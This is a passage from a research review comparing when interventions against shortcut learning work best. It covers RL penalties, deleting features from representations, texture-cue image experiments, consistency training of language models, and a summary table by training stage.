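An early penalty worked best, but the final scores make its advantage look larger than it was because the late runs started from a higher score. The score fell by about 0.15 to 0.18 with the early penalty and by about 0.03 to 0.13 with the late one.

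Another of Xu's runs suggests that late correction is possible but slow. In this 150-step run, with λ = 1 from the beginning, the score rose to about 0.89 and then settled at about 0.67. The shortcut formed despite the early penalty, but much of it later disappeared. The run that started after the rise had only 50 steps, which may have been too few for a similar drop.

The penalty can also make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. With λ = 1, a correct and well-formatted answer that does not change under shuffling scores 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.1. Accuracy fell from 0.82 without the penalty to 0.61 with λ = 1 and 0.55 with λ = 2. Xu attributes the drop to the shortcut having inflated the original accuracy, but the incentive to answer some questions incorrectly could account for part of it.

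The late correction may have been slow because this kind of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Once a model gives the same answer nearly every time, the method has little to compare. Similarly, in ordinary fine-tuning, examples that the model solves with high confidence using a shortcut lose their influence. Xu did not test this explanation, and the timing results come from one model, one penalty and one random seed.

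### How training can restore a removed feature

A well-timed intervention can still fail if later training undoes it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in a simple linear model. Each input consists of several intended features and one unwanted feature. An encoder turns the input into an internal representation, and a last layer makes the prediction. After training the model, the researchers delete the direction in the representation that carries the unwanted feature, then continue training with the deletion in place.

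Without the feature, the model makes larger errors, and these errors correlate with the feature. Gradient descent therefore changes the encoder so that the feature reaches the last layer along another direction, which the deletion leaves untouched. If the feature is unrelated to the others and the loss is the squared error, the first step of size η increases the model's reliance on it by

η · ‖v‖² · β,

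where β is the reliance before the deletion and v contains the last layer's weights for the remaining directions. The feature thus begins to return at the first step. But if it did not help predict the training labels, β would be zero and nothing would bring it back.

In a small nonlinear network that had trained for 10,000 steps, reliance on the feature returned within 100 steps of the deletion, and accuracy recovered to the best possible level. Repeating the deletion every 20 steps kept accuracy down for a few hundred steps, but after 600 to 800 steps the network had learned to use the feature in a nonlinear form that another deletion did not remove.

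A short run can keep part of the benefit if the intended features are correlated with the unwanted one. The model can then recover its accuracy either by relying more on the intended features or by rebuilding the unwanted one. At first it does both, and later it slowly shifts back to the unwanted feature. Let ρ measure the correlation and μ the speed of learning, which the calculation holds constant and equal for both kinds of feature. After a time t, the reliance that has returned, as a share of the original, is

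1 − ½ · (e^(−μ(1+ρ)t) + e^(−μ(1−ρ)t)).

The first exponential shrinks quickly, while the second shrinks slowly if ρ is close to 1. Fel and colleagues propose stopping when the extra weight on the intended features reaches its peak, at

t = ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) / (2μρ).

For three values of ρ, their formulas give the following results at that time. The last column shows how much of the increase in loss caused by the deletion remains.

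| ρ | Reliance that has returned | Increase in loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 53% | 2% |

Even in the best of these cases, slightly more than half of the reliance returns. This is still less than for an unrelated feature, where recovering the loss equally well would restore about 85 percent of the reliance. With ρ = 0.95, training ten times as long brings the reliance to 81 percent, and it continues to approach 100 percent.

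Fel and colleagues conclude that such interventions suit fine-tuning better than pretraining, because a short run can stop before most of the reliance returns. The calculation supports this only for highly correlated features in a linear model, although simulations with another loss function show the same two phases. The benefit could also disappear during a long fine-tuning run.

This seems to contradict the MNLI results of Tu and colleagues, in which longer fine-tuning made BERT rely less on word overlap. The difference is that the unwanted feature in the linear model improves predictions even when the model uses all the intended features. In MNLI, relying on word overlap causes errors on minority examples, and overlap adds little once a model compares the sentences correctly.

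An intervention can also be updated as a feature's direction changes during training. Fel and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, and penalized the network for using the background. Every 100 steps, they recalculated the direction to penalize from 64 birds, each shown on both land and water. Accuracy in the worst group reached 93 to 97.7 percent, depending on the form of the penalty, compared with 51.6 percent after ordinary training. As in the earlier bird experiments, the network already had useful features from pretraining.

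### Early corrections followed by ordinary training

Experiments on image classifiers confirm that an early correction can disappear quickly. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid textures over photographs of ten kinds of object (*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*). They varied how often the texture matched the object in the first phase of training, and made the texture a highly reliable clue in the second. They tested the networks on images whose texture belonged to a different class from the object.

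| Texture matched in the first phase | Accuracy after the first phase | After one epoch of the second | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |

Making the texture unreliable in the first phase clearly helped, but one epoch of the second phase removed most of the benefit. By the end, all the networks followed the texture every time. The benefit lasted longer on simpler images of handwritten digits. After one epoch of the second phase, a small network that had started with 25 percent of textures matching still reached 63.3 percent accuracy, compared with 3.2 percent for one that had started with all textures matching. Park and colleagues conclude that the clue has to remain unreliable throughout training.

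A correction made after training can fade in the same way if training resumes. *BiasFlow* (2026) tested this on recognizing blond hair in celebrity photographs. After last-layer retraining, the researchers trained the whole network for another 30 epochs on the original biased data. Worst-group accuracy ended at 43.7 percent, close to the 40.9 percent of a network that had never been corrected. When they had also regularized the rest of the network, accuracy ended at 63.5 percent. Last-layer retraining alone had left the shortcut in the earlier layers, so the network could easily return to it with further training.

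Later training that does not reward the shortcut may do less harm. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes methods that make language models follow misleading cues less often. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, both the corrected models and the uncorrected original followed such cues more often than before. Once the researchers subtracted the original model's increase, none of the methods tested on Gemma models showed a clear relapse on the main test. On cues kept out of training, models corrected with some of the methods did relapse more than the original model.

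### Comparing the stages

Data that a model can build on, such as code or abstract exercises, worked best when introduced early. A model's tendency to choose certain actions could change near the end of pretraining. Starting early helped against shortcuts in reinforcement learning, but a temporary correction lasted only while later training did little to encourage the shortcut. The reasons in the table are mostly hypotheses, because few of the experiments tested why the timing mattered.

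| Stage | Intervention | About shortcuts? | Best timing found | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Safety data, standard decoding (Sam and colleagues) | No | Start after 20–60% in most tests | The model first learns general language |
| Pretraining | Safety data, SafeBeam (Sam and colleagues) | No | Start at 0%, except under optimized attacks | More time to link the tag to harmful text |
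| Pretraining | Code (*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*) | No | Early | The model adapts less easily later |
| Pretraining | Abstract data (*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*) | No | Before language data | Language learning can build on it |
| Pretraining | Documents about well-behaved AI (Tice and colleagues) | No | The last 10% gives most of the benefit | The model already understands the situations |
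| Pretraining | Suppressing an attention pattern (Chen and colleagues) | No, the pattern is useful | End well before step 6,000 | Another strategy is forming around that step |
| Reinforcement learning | Penalty for answers that ignore frame order (Xu) | Yes | Before about step 16 | The model's answers still vary |
| Training after removal | Deleting a feature (Fel and colleagues) | Yes | Only a short run afterwards | The data still reward the feature |
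| Image classification | Making a texture unreliable (Park and colleagues) | Yes | Throughout training | Reliable textures quickly restore the shortcut |
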